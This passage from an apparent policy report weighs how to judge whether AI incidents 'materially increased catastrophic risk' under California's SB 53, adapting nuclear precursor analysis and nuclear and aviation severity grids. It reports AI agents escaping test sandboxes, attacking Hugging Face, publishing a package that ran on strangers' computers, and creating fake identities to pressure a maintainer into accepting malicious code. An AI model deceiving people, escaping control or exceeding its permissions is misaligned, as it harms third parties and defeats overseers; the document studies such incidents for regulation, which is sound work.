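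Under the revealed-risk reading, the result depends on whose estimate of the risk is used. OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs, so the July attack should have surprised them less than it surprised state officials. If the test uses the developer's own estimate, a company that already knew its safeguards were weak would have less to report than one that had believed they were strong. The legislature can't have wanted that. Measuring the change against what state officials knew avoids this problem, but the developer must then guess what they believe.

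"Increased" could also compare the new model with older ones. Risk may have risen months before the incident, when the company trained a model more willing to deceive, and the incident then revealed the increase. This reading doesn't require a theory of anyone's beliefs, but it requires an older model or an earlier date for comparison, and SB 53 doesn't specify either.

Escalation probability fits worst, because "increased" implies a comparison with a baseline and escalation probability has none. Rules in other fields do use escalation probability, though.

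### Rules that already cover harmless events

Regulators of aircraft and medical devices have long required reports of events that hurt nobody, and the European Union has begun to do so for AI. None of these regulators asks the reporter to show that overall risk has gone up.

| Rule | Harmless event that counts | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights | Whether the breach happened and was serious |
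| Annex 13 to the international civil aviation convention | An incident whose circumstances indicate a "high probability of an accident" | How close this event came |
| US medical device reporting rule | A malfunction likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it happened again | How bad a repeat would be |
| EU medical device regulation | An incident that "might have led or might lead" to death or a serious decline in health | Whether serious harm was possible |

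The EU's AI Act is not much broader than SB 53. It defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and its examples include cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights.

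OpenAI has signed the code, and an attack by its agents on another company looks like a clear case under it. The main doubt is whether the code covers an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. That doubt may not matter, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, also took part. Either way, OpenAI can settle the question from its logs without estimating catastrophic risk.

Aviation's test expresses an escalation probability in words rather than as a number. According to a note in Annex 13, an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result. Two airliners that miss each other by a few metres have had a serious incident, even if the airspace is no more dangerous afterwards.

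Aviation's test of a high probability of an accident would work badly for AI catastrophes if copied directly. An aviation accident can be one death or serious damage to one aircraft, so an event can realistically have a high probability of causing one. Hardly any AI event will have a high probability of causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A theft of model weights with a 3 in 10,000 chance of leading to catastrophe would fall far short of the test, though few people would want the theft to go unreported. An AI rule based on the aviation test would need either a lower probability threshold or a less severe outcome.

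Under the American medical device rule, a manufacturer assumes that a malfunction will recur, so it doesn't have to estimate how likely that is. Under Food and Drug Administration guidance, the malfunction is reportable if the chance that a recurrence would cause death or serious injury is more than remote. For an AI escape, the equivalent would be to assume that agents get out again, perhaps from a different test or with a different target, and ask whether serious harm would be likely. The hard question of how different the next escape may be would remain, but nobody would have to argue about whether the patch will hold. Filing a report under the device rule is also not an admission that the device caused harm. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer must explain why its incident qualifies, and for the deception category this means stating in writing that its model showed increased catastrophic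 risk.

"Might have led" in the EU device regulation is the loosest wording of the four, and read literally it has no lower limit. The regulation is useful for this problem because it requires a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable to report it anyway, within the normal deadline, which is usually 15 days for a serious incident. SB 53 also sets a 15-day deadline but has no rule for doubtful cases. Adding one would answer much of Arnold and Llerena's objection without changing the definition.

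### How large an increase is "material"

SB 53 uses "material" several times but does not define it. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to mass harm. So "materially increased catastrophic risk" means a material increase in a risk that must already be material. An increase from one negligible level to another can't count, even if the second is many times the first.

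American securities law has the most developed account of the word "material". In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied this test to a merger under negotiation, which might never happen. The Court held that materiality depends on weighing the probability of the event against its magnitude. It rejected the clear rule that companies wanted, under which talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure.

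A small probability of catastrophe can therefore be material because the harm would be so large. In the earlier example, the regulator's estimate rose from 1.1 to 4.8 in 10,000 after an escape. That increase of 3.7 in 10,000 adds $370,000 of expected loss if the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, and $37 million if it would cost $100 billion. Only the first amount is trivial to a large AI company. SB 53 sets a minimum for the damage but no maximum, so an assessor has to choose which disasters to count.

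As a rough comparison, an event that added a risk of 3.7 in 10,000 would count as a precursor under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's thresholds, but not a significant one. Those thresholds apply to core damage, though, and to risk that a failure added, so they can't be used to define "material" for risk that an event revealed.

Evidence can be material under securities law without being conclusive. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company had not told investors about reports that users of its cold remedy lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously held that statistical significance was not required, because doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence and a reasonable investor might too. A single AI escape could be material on the same reasoning.

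The analogy to securities law has limits. A California court doesn't have to adopt the securities meaning of "materially" and could read it as "substantially". Securities law also relies on a reasonable shareholder, whose interests everyone roughly understands, but SB 53 names no equivalent. A reasonable member of the public, a reasonable emergency official and a reasonable AI engineer might disagree about whether 3.7 in 10,000 is important. Weighing probability against magnitude also needs some lower limit; otherwise, even a tiny chance of human extinction would make an event material.

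### Attempts to change the law, and the lawsuit

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after the governor signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it proposed to define as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

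That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring a finding about catastrophe. But it would not cover a human stealing a model's weights. It apparently also would not cover agents that gain administrator access to the developer's own research cluster, since no third party is involved.

The request came late. The legislative session ended on August 31, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). In September, Newsom signed a law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks, and *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites that law. Such reviewers could eventually help judge incidents, but certifying them doesn't change which incidents a developer must report.

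California lawmakers were still promising new bills at an oversight hearing on October 27 (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). On November 18, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. New wording may not quickly settle which incidents count. A 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

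In mid-November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets the state act against dangers to a considerable number of people. Neither law requires proof that catastrophic risk materially increased, so an event too minor to report under SB 53 can still lead to penalties and a court order.

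The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If the figure is right, it matters a good deal for estimating risk, because 80 escapes support a very different view of a company's safeguards than one does. The state obtained the figure by investigating after a public scandal.

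Bonta also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models and test environment. That hurts OpenAI in a negligence-style argument, but it would help OpenAI under a reporting test based on what the developer learned, since an event that OpenAI should have expected revealed little to it.

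## Tracing the paths from an event to a catastrophe

SB 53 includes a test of whether an event materially increased catastrophic risk, but no method for applying it. The most developed method comes from nuclear power. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, whose analysts estimate how close faults and mishaps that did not damage a reactor came to damaging the core. The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June.

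The programme grew out of a 1975 study and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study was the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear plants. Engineers listed the ways a reactor could reach core damage and estimated a probability for each. According to Sattison, a review group recommended in 1978 using the same method to analyse precursors as they occurred. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a relief valve stuck open, and the programme began that summer. A valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977 without damaging the core. NRC analysts later estimated that the Davis-Besse event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage.

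### From an incident report to a probability

The law requires plant owners to report failures of safety functions and departures from the terms of their licence. Reviewers at the Idaho National Laboratory screen these reports and keep those that describe events such as a loss of outside power, a coolant leak, a failed safety system or a shutdown with complications, along with anything else that in their experience could have led to core damage. Owners filed 165 reports in 2024 and the reviewers screened out 141, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

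Analysts screening an event need to limit which further failures they imagine. Lochbaum (2015) points out in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* that if analysts paired every event with a burst reactor vessel, a burned-out light bulb in an office at the plant would be a precursor.

Next, an analyst finds the event's place on the plant's event trees. An event tree starts from an event and branches at each safeguard, with a probability on each branch. The tree for a large coolant leak at Davis-Besse has three safeguards: tanks that flood the core, pumps that inject more water, and a system that collects and recirculates the leaked water. The core is safe only if all three work, so one path through the tree ends safely and three end in core damage. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each damaging path and adds the results. The probability on a branch usually comes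 from a fault tree, which breaks a safeguard's failure down into failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and people.

The first event trees were crude. Sattison describes one generic set for each of the two American reactor types, covering four starting events. Modern risk models are much larger. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) count 309 event trees and 21,730 basic events in the model of one Swiss plant.

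Analysts then change the model to match what happened, following a rule that the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008) calls "failure memory". They mark whatever failed as failed and leave whatever worked, or was never needed, at its ordinary chance of failing. If they also treated the successes as certain, every harmless event would get a probability of zero, because something always worked in the end. They also don't swap the failure that occurred for another. If pump A broke, they don't assume that a more important pump B broke instead, except in a side calculation.

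Under the same rule, an analyst of the attack on Hugging Face would count OpenAI's sandbox as failed. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intruders, but the analyst would still assign it its ordinary chance of missing them. Working out the rest would take models and data that may not exist.

Analysts first compute the result as if nobody repaired anything, then allow for the chance that staff would have made repairs. Plant owners often argue for a generous allowance. The NRC counts a rescue measure only if it existed at the time, with written procedures and staff trained to use it.

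The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama, shows why. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables that controlled the emergency cooling of two reactors. Lochbaum recounts that staff fetched cable from a warehouse and rigged up power to non-emergency pumps, which kept the reactors cool. But no rule required the warehouse to stock spare cable, and one mistake could have ruined the effort. The fire's probability, about 4 in 10, is the highest on the NRC's list of significant precursors.

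The final step is the calculation. If the event started an accident sequence, the result is an escalation probability, which the NRC calls the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

CCDP = P(core damage | the starting event and the failures that came with it)

Other events are faults that lasted for a time while nothing called on the broken part. For these the analyst computes the increase over the ordinary core damage probability (CDP) for the same period:

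Increase = CCDP while the fault lasted − CDP for the same period

The increase is a form of added risk, except that it covers the time the fault lasted rather than the future.

The thresholds of 1 in a million for a precursor and 1 in 1,000 for a significant one apply to both measures. Precursors that score at least 1 in 10,000 but fall short of significant are called "important", according to the NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. For starting events, the precursor threshold is higher at some plants, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list. At these plants, even a plain loss of the normal cooling-water supply scores above 1 in a million, and a starting event counts only if it scores higher than that loss would.

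### A pump out of service for 30 days

Suppose a nuclear plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core alone. The plant needs them 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. When needed, each pump fails 2% of the time, and both fail together 0.1% of the time, which damages the core. An inspector discovers that one pump has been broken for 30 days, during which the plant didn't need it.

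The chance of a demand in those 30 days was 0.1 × 30/365, or about 0.82%. With one pump broken, a demand would have damaged the core if the other pump failed:

CCDP = 0.0082 × 0.02 = 1.64 in 10,000

With both pumps in order, the probability for the same 30 days would have been:

CDP = 0.0082 × 0.001 = 0.08 in 10,000

The increase is about 1.6 in 10,000, so the broken pump counts as an "important" precursor but not a "significant" one. A month with one pump added more risk than a normal year of operation, for which the plant's risk is 1 in 10,000.

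Suppose a demand did come during the 30 days, and the working pump started and cooled the core. The analyst gives the demand a probability of one, sets the broken pump to failed, and keeps the 2% chance of failure for the pump that worked. The CCDP is therefore 2%, more than 100 times the increase computed above, although the plant was in the same state in both versions. An assessor judging how well a company maintains its safeguards should treat the two versions much alike, while one judging how close the core came to damage should treat them differently.

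### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant inspected the nozzles that carry the control rods through the lid, or head, of the reactor vessel and found three leaking. During repairs, they discovered that corrosion around one nozzle had eaten through the head's main layer of steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining to hold back the coolant over about 16.5 square inches. The nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called this the most serious safety issue facing the US commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island (GAO 2004).

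The owner found two more faults later that year. After a leak, pumps have to draw water from a sump at the bottom of the building. Debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the sump's screen. The high-pressure pumps would also have broken down if that water carried even a little fibre.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated the increase in the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000 for the year before the discovery. Analysts considered the three faults together because all three had existed throughout that year.

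The hardest part was estimating the chance that the head would burst. Experts estimated how large the cavity had been a year earlier and how long it had been growing. Analysts combined these estimates with possible rates of corrosion and cracking, simulated many histories of the head, and checked whether the remaining metal would have held in each one. It held in about 80% of them. In most of the others the leak was small, but in 2.6% it was large. By comparison, the ordinary chance of a large leak is about 5 in a million a year.

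The analysts then entered these probabilities in the event trees. For the most important path, they multiplied a 2.6% chance of a large leak by a 20% chance that the sump would clog and an 80% chance that the pumps would then fail for lack of water, which gives 4.2 in 1,000. Including a small chance that operators would not start the recirculation system raises the path's probability to 4.4 in 1,000.

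| Leak | Chance in the year | Main way the safeguards fail | Core damage, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2.6% | Sump clogs (20%) and pumps then fail (80%) | 4.4 |
| Medium | 1.5% | Operators don't cool the reactor quickly enough (6%) and high-pressure pumps break (certain) | 0.9 |
| Medium | 1.5% | Sump clogs (3%) and pumps then fail (50%) | 0.3 |
| Small | 17% | Operators don't cool the reactor (0.1%) and high-pressure pumps break (certain) | 0.2 |
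| All other paths | | | 0.4 |

The total is 6.2 in 1,000. Subtracting the plant's ordinary risk of 0.06 in 1,000 leaves about 6.1, which the NRC rounds to 6.

The analysts could not give a proper margin of error, so they varied their assumptions one at a time. The estimates ranged from 2 in 1,000, if the sump was as reliable as older studies had assumed, to 4 in 100, if it was certain to fail, an assumption they considered unrealistic. The figure of 6 in 1,000 is therefore best quoted with a warning that it could easily be three times too high or several times too low. The classification is much more certain than the number because every version of the full calculation exceeded the 1 in 1,000 threshold.

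Core damage can also occur without harming the public. When the NRC (2004) released the preliminary result, it stressed that the figure did not estimate the chance of a radioactive release, because the concrete containment building was sound. An AI version of the method that used SB 53's threshold would have to trace its paths further, to deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

### Paths missing from the trees

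An event tree contains only the paths that somebody thought of, and a missing path usually makes the estimate too low. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30% of American precursors between 2000 and 2010, and they note that nobody can prove a set of paths complete.

At Davis-Besse, for example, the NRC had proposed that the plant shut down for inspection by January 1, 2002, but let the reactor run for about six more weeks. GAO concluded that the process behind this decision "lacked credibility". The concern at the time was that a cracked nozzle might break off. Analysts later put the risk from that path alone at 6 in a million for the six weeks, or about 5 in 100,000 for a full year. The risk from all the faults together was more than 100 times the full-year figure. The nozzle calculation may have been sound, but most of the risk came from a cavity nobody knew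 about.

When an event fits none of the existing trees, the programme's analysts extend the model or build a new tree, and they can use the addition for later events. Sattison regards a noteworthy event that nobody can place on a tree as a sign that the model may be inadequate, so precursors also test the trees. In 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked information, but by 1997 it set aside none.

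Some categories of hazard were still missing from the models long after that. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models only in 2017, and began including high winds in its analyses of faulty equipment in 2020. As of July 2024, most of the models still left out fires and floods inside the plant, even though a fire is the highest-rated event on the NRC's list. Analysts fill such gaps with rougher estimates, often taken from the plant owner's studies. That is better than nothing, provided they say which part of the answer is rough. The worst outcome is that an event nobody could analyse appears in the records as one with no risk.

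### Failures that share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the right answer only if each probability takes the earlier failures into account. In the pump example, each pump fails 2% of the time. If the pumps failed independently, both would fail together 0.04% of the time, but they fail together 0.1% of the time because some causes, such as a bad batch of oil or a careless repair, affect both.

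This affects the estimate for the broken pump. If each pump fails 2% of the time and both fail together 0.1% of the time, then when one has failed, the other has a 5% chance of having failed too. The 2% used earlier is right only if the analyst knows that the cause could affect only the broken pump. If the cause is unknown, 5% is the better figure, and the estimated increase goes from 1.6 to 4 in 10,000. If both pumps contain the same defective part, the second might have a 50% chance of failing. The increase would then be about 4 in 1,000, and the broken pump would be a significant precursor.

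Real plants have had such failures. In 1971 workers at the Robinson plant remounted new oil-pressure switches on a wall about 15 feet away, and both emergency generators then failed when tested.

The NRC estimates shared failures from experience, and by 2008 it kept data on them for 42 kinds of component. This works well for pumps and valves, which fail often enough for their failures to be counted, but much less well for unusual maintenance errors.

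Faults with different causes can also combine, and the programme handles this better than methods that rate each fault alone. The NRC's analysts computed the risk from the Davis-Besse faults both separately and together. The corroded head alone added about 6 in 10,000, the sump about 1 in a million and the pumps about 3 in a million. These sum to about 6 in 10,000, a tenth of the figure the analysts got when they computed the faults together. The sump and the pumps hardly mattered while a leak was very unlikely, but the corroded head made a leak likely. OpenAI's faults overlapped similarly in July 2026, when the package server was open to the internet, the filters were off and no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. Rating each of these faults alone could badly understate the risk.

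The programme can still miss overlaps. Its analysts look back through at most a year of a plant's reports. Owners don't usually have to report the failure of one unit in a system that has several, so the analysts rely on inspectors to tell them about it. If a later report shows that something else was broken at the same time, the NRC looks for the overlap when it analyses that report, but it does not redo the finished analysis.

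### Counting the same risk twice

The programme's first report estimated an accident rate by adding up the probabilities for every precursor and dividing by the years of operation. Its analysts selected 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979 from about 19,400 incident reports, and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years.

This sum tends to be too high. Imagine that plants like the one with two pumps run for a total of 10,000 years. They face 1,000 demands, and on average both pumps fail in one of them, so the true number of accidents is one. An analyst who follows the failure-memory rule gets a different total:

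| What happened | Demands | Probability given to each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pumps worked | 961 | 0.1% | 0.96 |
| One pump failed | 38 | 2% | 0.76 |
| Both pumps failed | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 2.72 |

The total is nearly three times the true figure. The 0.1% in the top row already includes the chance that one pump fails and then the other does, and the lower rows count that chance again. If analysts gave all 1,000 demands 0.1%, whatever happened in them, the total would be right, but they would learn nothing from any particular demand.

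Wheatley and colleagues raise the same problem about Three Mile Island. The NRC gave it a probability of 1 because the core was damaged, though the valve could have closed. A 1998 Los Alamos conference paper, *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, compared the simple sum with three other estimators to see how much the bias matters in practice. It could compare the estimators only with one another, because nobody knows the true accident rate.

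The NRC has mainly responded by no longer relying on the sum. According to Sattison, the reports for 1984 to 1986 no longer gave an accident rate, and the NRC now tracks how many precursors occur each year. Leaving out routine shutdowns also helps. In the example, this removes the top row and lowers the total to about 1.8.

One weakness of counting precursors is that the count depends on what owners must report. Lochbaum found that they filed 3,861 reports in 1981 and 370 in fiscal 2013, and he attributes the drop to changes in the reporting rules. The NRC thinks its early screening missed precursors in the 1970s and 1980s, which would make the real improvement since then larger than the counts show. Still, the most serious events have become rare. The NRC's 2024 list has more than 50 significant precursors since 1969, the latest at Davis-Besse in 2002. The NRC told Congress that no event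 at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", which include being a significant precursor.

Double counting can also happen within a single estimate. The NRC's models already include maintenance that takes an emergency generator out of service about 1.5% of the time, or 32 hours in three months. If one generator was broken for three months and the other was out for maintenance for 15 hours during that period, the model already accounts for the overlap. If the second generator was out for a week, the overlap is longer than the model allows for, so the analyst splits the period in two, treating the second generator as certainly unavailable for that week and as certainly not in maintenance for the rest.

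### How much of the past to hold fixed

Applying failure memory takes judgment, because someone has to decide what counts as "what happened". At Davis-Besse this choice mattered more than any other. Analysts estimated that the cavity workers found would have burst only at pressures well above normal, and that the chance of this in a year was about 2 in 10,000. If they had held the cavity at that size, it could have added no more than 2 in 10,000 to the risk of core damage. Instead they treated its size as uncertain and asked how far the corrosion could have gone before anyone looked, which gave the roughly one in five chance that the head would leak.

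I'd be misleading to call either number wrong, since they answer different questions.

The small number is for a head as workers found it, while the large one is for a head that nobody was watching. The NRC's choice seems better for judging how the plant was run, because only the date of the inspection stopped the cavity from growing. But the result depends on the judgment of a few experts, and the NRC acknowledged that different experts or different questions might have produced a different answer.

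An assessor of an AI escape has the same choice. They can hold fixed the target that the agents happened to pick, or only the fact that the agents got out and looked for one. The second option will usually give a higher probability, so two assessors should agree on which to use before they compare numbers.

### Whether the number arrives in time

Lochbaum argues that the programme changes nothing because the plant and the industry have already made or planned their repairs by the time an analysis is finished. The Davis-Besse case partly supports him. The final analysis came out in January 2005, almost three years after the discovery. The NRC did not wait for that result before acting, and kept the plant shut until the owner had corrected the faults.

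The NRC values the programme for other reasons. It uses the programme to rank events, correct the risk models and tell Congress whether serious precursors are becoming more common. It also says that its analyses have become much faster in recent years. Lochbaum's objection is weaker when a decision depends on the estimate, as it would under SB 53, but SB 53 gives the developer only 15 days to report. The NRC's separate quick estimates take several days, and its analysts can work that fast because they built the event trees before the event.

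## Rating an event by the safeguards that were left

Precursor analysis needs event trees and failure rates, and most of these do not exist for AI systems. The nuclear industry and the airlines also have simpler methods. Raters judge how bad the accident could have been and which safeguards were left to prevent it, then look up the score in a grid.

### The nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, such as Three Mile Island (Level 5) and Chernobyl (Level 7). An event that only weakened safeguards can reach Level 3 at most.

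The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out the rules in *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). For most facilities other than running reactors, a rater works out the worst accident that would have been physically possible if every relevant safeguard had failed. The rater then counts the independent "safety layers" that still worked.

| Layers left | Worst accident: Level 5 to 7 | Worst accident: Level 3 or 4 | Worst accident: Level 1 or 2 |
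|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The rater can add one level if the event exposed bad procedures, a poor safety culture or a common cause that could disable several safeguards. The result can't exceed the bottom figure in the column.

A layer should fail no more than about once in every 100 times it is needed. An alarm counts as a layer only if somebody will respond to it in time. Two pumps that can each do the whole job count as two layers, unless both depend on a support system that has no backup.

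The manual includes a real case at an unnamed station with two reactors. Ice partly blocked a water intake, and all four of the station's auxiliary generators tripped within four minutes. For about an hour, Unit 2's only power supplies were the outside grid and its own two main generators. Later that morning, the grid's voltage fell, both main generators tripped and the unit lost grid power. By then staff had restarted two auxiliary generators, which kept half of the core's cooling blowers turning.

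Unit 2 nominally had four auxiliary generators, two main generators and the power grid, but one block of ice disabled all four auxiliary generators, and one disturbance on the power grid caused the loss of every other source. The IAEA rated the event Level 3, using separate tables for running reactors that also account for how likely a challenge to the safeguards was. The rating grid above gives the same answer if the rater counts the main generators and the power grid as one layer. The IAEA did not lower the rating for the short duration, because the unit was likely to lose the power grid and soon did.

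The scale puts a single death from radiation at Level 4, above every harmless event, even one that was a single failure away from a meltdown. That ranking is odd for anyone worried about catastrophes, though it makes some sense for a scale meant to tell the public how serious an event was. An assessor of AI events can borrow the scale's method for ranking harmless events without keeping them all below Level 4.

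Counting the remaining safeguards also works better for accidents than for attacks. Someone with stolen model weights can look for the weakest safeguard and try again after each failed attempt. The IAEA's ratings exclude malicious acts that deliberately expose people to radiation.

### The airlines' method

Airline safety specialists developed Event Risk Classification between 2007 and 2010. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) describes it in *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024). A rater answers two questions. If the event had escalated into an accident, how severe would the most credible accident have been? How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

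The rater has to imagine an actual accident, not an intermediate stage. Nisula (2010) gives the example of a cigarette butt found in an aircraft lavatory, with no fire. The accidents to consider include a fire that injures passengers or brings the aircraft down, even though a discarded butt rarely leads to either. The rater accounts for this low probability when answering the second question, by choosing a column further to the left if they think the barriers were good.

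| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are the standard values, which an airline may change. They can be applied to an Air Canada jet that approached San Francisco one night in July 2017. The crew lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting to take off. The crew broke off the landing, and the jet came within about 60 feet of the ground before it climbed.

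The most credible accident was a collision with a full airliner, which belongs in the top row. The controller told the crew to climb only after they had begun to do so, so almost the only safeguard left was the crew's own eyesight. A rater who thinks pilots usually notice in time might call the barriers minimal and score the event 500, while one who thinks this crew got lucky would score it 2,500. Either score would put the event near the top of an airline's list.

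The score covers only what could have followed the event. ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* explains that raters leave out the probability of the event itself. The score is therefore a rough measure of how likely the event was to escalate, weighted by severity, and it can't show whether the event added risk.

European regulators leave less of the severity rating to the rater's judgment. Under EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020), the rater picks the most likely type of accident, and the potential loss of life depends on the size of the aircraft and how close it was to populated areas. An AI version could set severity in advance by the kind of system an agent reached, so that a hospital network always ranked above a test server.

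Adapting the method to AI would take some work. ICAO notes that it requires a model of the industry's barriers, that it treats accidents as simple chains of events, and that nobody has reviewed it since 2010.

### Safeguards that fail together

Both grids depend on an accurate count of the safeguards that were left. Suppose an AI test has a sandbox, a filter on dangerous commands and a monitor that can stop the run, and each fails once in 100 escape attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if somebody launches one run in 1,000 with a configuration that disables all three, they fail together slightly more than once in 1,000 attempts, about a thousand times as often.

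A rater using the nuclear grid needs to notice the shared configuration but doesn't need these numbers. If the worst possible accident is Level 5 or above, an event is rated Level 1 with three layers left and Level 3 with only one.

The IAEA can also raise a rating for a shared weakness that has not yet disabled anything. At one plant, a pipe that feeds emergency cooling water had a tiny leak, and the other emergency pipes had similar, smaller defects. A burst pipe would have rated Level 2 at most. The IAEA took off one level because the pipe had only leaked, then added it back because the same defect could have disabled every pipe.

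The Institute for Security and Technology compared the escapes and unauthorised actions by AI agents in mid-2026 in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). In every case, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time and the agents had some route to the internet. OpenAI's hacking tests ran with neither filters nor monitoring, so a rater who counted these as two layers of protection would overstate how many safeguards were left.

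### Searching for the worse outcome

A grid gives an event a score but doesn't show how the accident would have happened. Analysts can show this with downward counterfactual analysis, in which they look for small changes that would have made a past event much worse. Woo (2021), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, argues that actuaries treat past losses as fixed, although events could have gone differently. In a statement from Lloyd's (2017), the London insurance market, Woo said the method could reduce bias in models that all rely on the same historical data, and suggested that regulators use it to stress-test those models.

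In the blocked intake event, for example, Unit 2 lost the grid at 11:43. No auxiliary generator had been available from 09:33 to 10:35, so if the grid had failed 68 minutes earlier, the cooling blowers would have had no power until a line was restored, which took 10 minutes that day. An analyst would next ask how hot the fuel would have become in 10 minutes, and what could have delayed the repair.

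It is easy to invent a frightening story, so each change to what happened needs an estimate of how likely it was. If the grid was bound to fail once that day and was equally likely to fail at any minute, the chance that it would fail during those 62 minutes was about 4%, which is high enough to take the change seriously.

The same search works on a control failure. In one of the Anthropic cases that IST describes, Claude Mythos 5 published a software package on a public site as part of a hacking exercise. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. At that rate, it would have reached 360 computers in a day. To turn this into an event with 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, an analyst would have to change much more than the time online, probably including what the package did and who installed it.

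### Rating a control failure

A case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is harder to rate on the two grids. During a cyber test, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. According to IST, it created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who recognised the attempt and refused the code. The institute found no evidence of harm.

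The testers had permitted internet access and switched off the model providers' filters, so the maintainer was the main safeguard left. Maintainers would probably refuse such code fewer than 99 times in 100. In the XZ Utils affair, exposed in 2024, messages sent under fake identities pressed an overworked maintainer to share control of a widely used compression tool, and an attacker added a back door. An engineer discovered it only because he looked into why some logins were half a second slow. A rater should not count that kind of lucky discovery as a layer of protection.

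On the nuclear grid, it hardly matters whether one layer of safeguards was left or none, because both are in the same row. The rating then depends only on the worst possible accident. If that is a mass disaster, the event gets the highest rating a harmless event can get.

The airline grid is much more sensitive. Suppose three raters agree that the barriers were minimal. One thinks users would have found the code before it did much damage, and scores the event 20. Another thinks the code would have done serious damage at a few companies, and scores it 100. The third imagines an attack through thousands of computers at once, and scores it 500. If they also disagree about the maintainer, the scores could range from 4 to 2,500.

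Some of this disagreement is about facts that raters could look up, such as how many people use the project and whether hospitals or power companies do. Raters should settle those before they argue about what is "credible". They could also report two scores, one for the most credible accident and one for the worst accident they can't rule out, because a catastrophe is seldom the most credible outcome.

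The most surprising part of the case was that the agent deceived a person without anyone prompting it to. This is revealed risk, and neither grid has a good place for it. The extra level that the IAEA allows for a common cause comes closest, because the same tendency could defeat safeguards in other tests.

### Severity scales for AI incidents

Several scales made for AI measure only harm. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores the impact of incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Such scales barely distinguish between events that caused little harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applied a harm scale to incidents involving autonomous vehicles and rated 96% of them negligible or minor.

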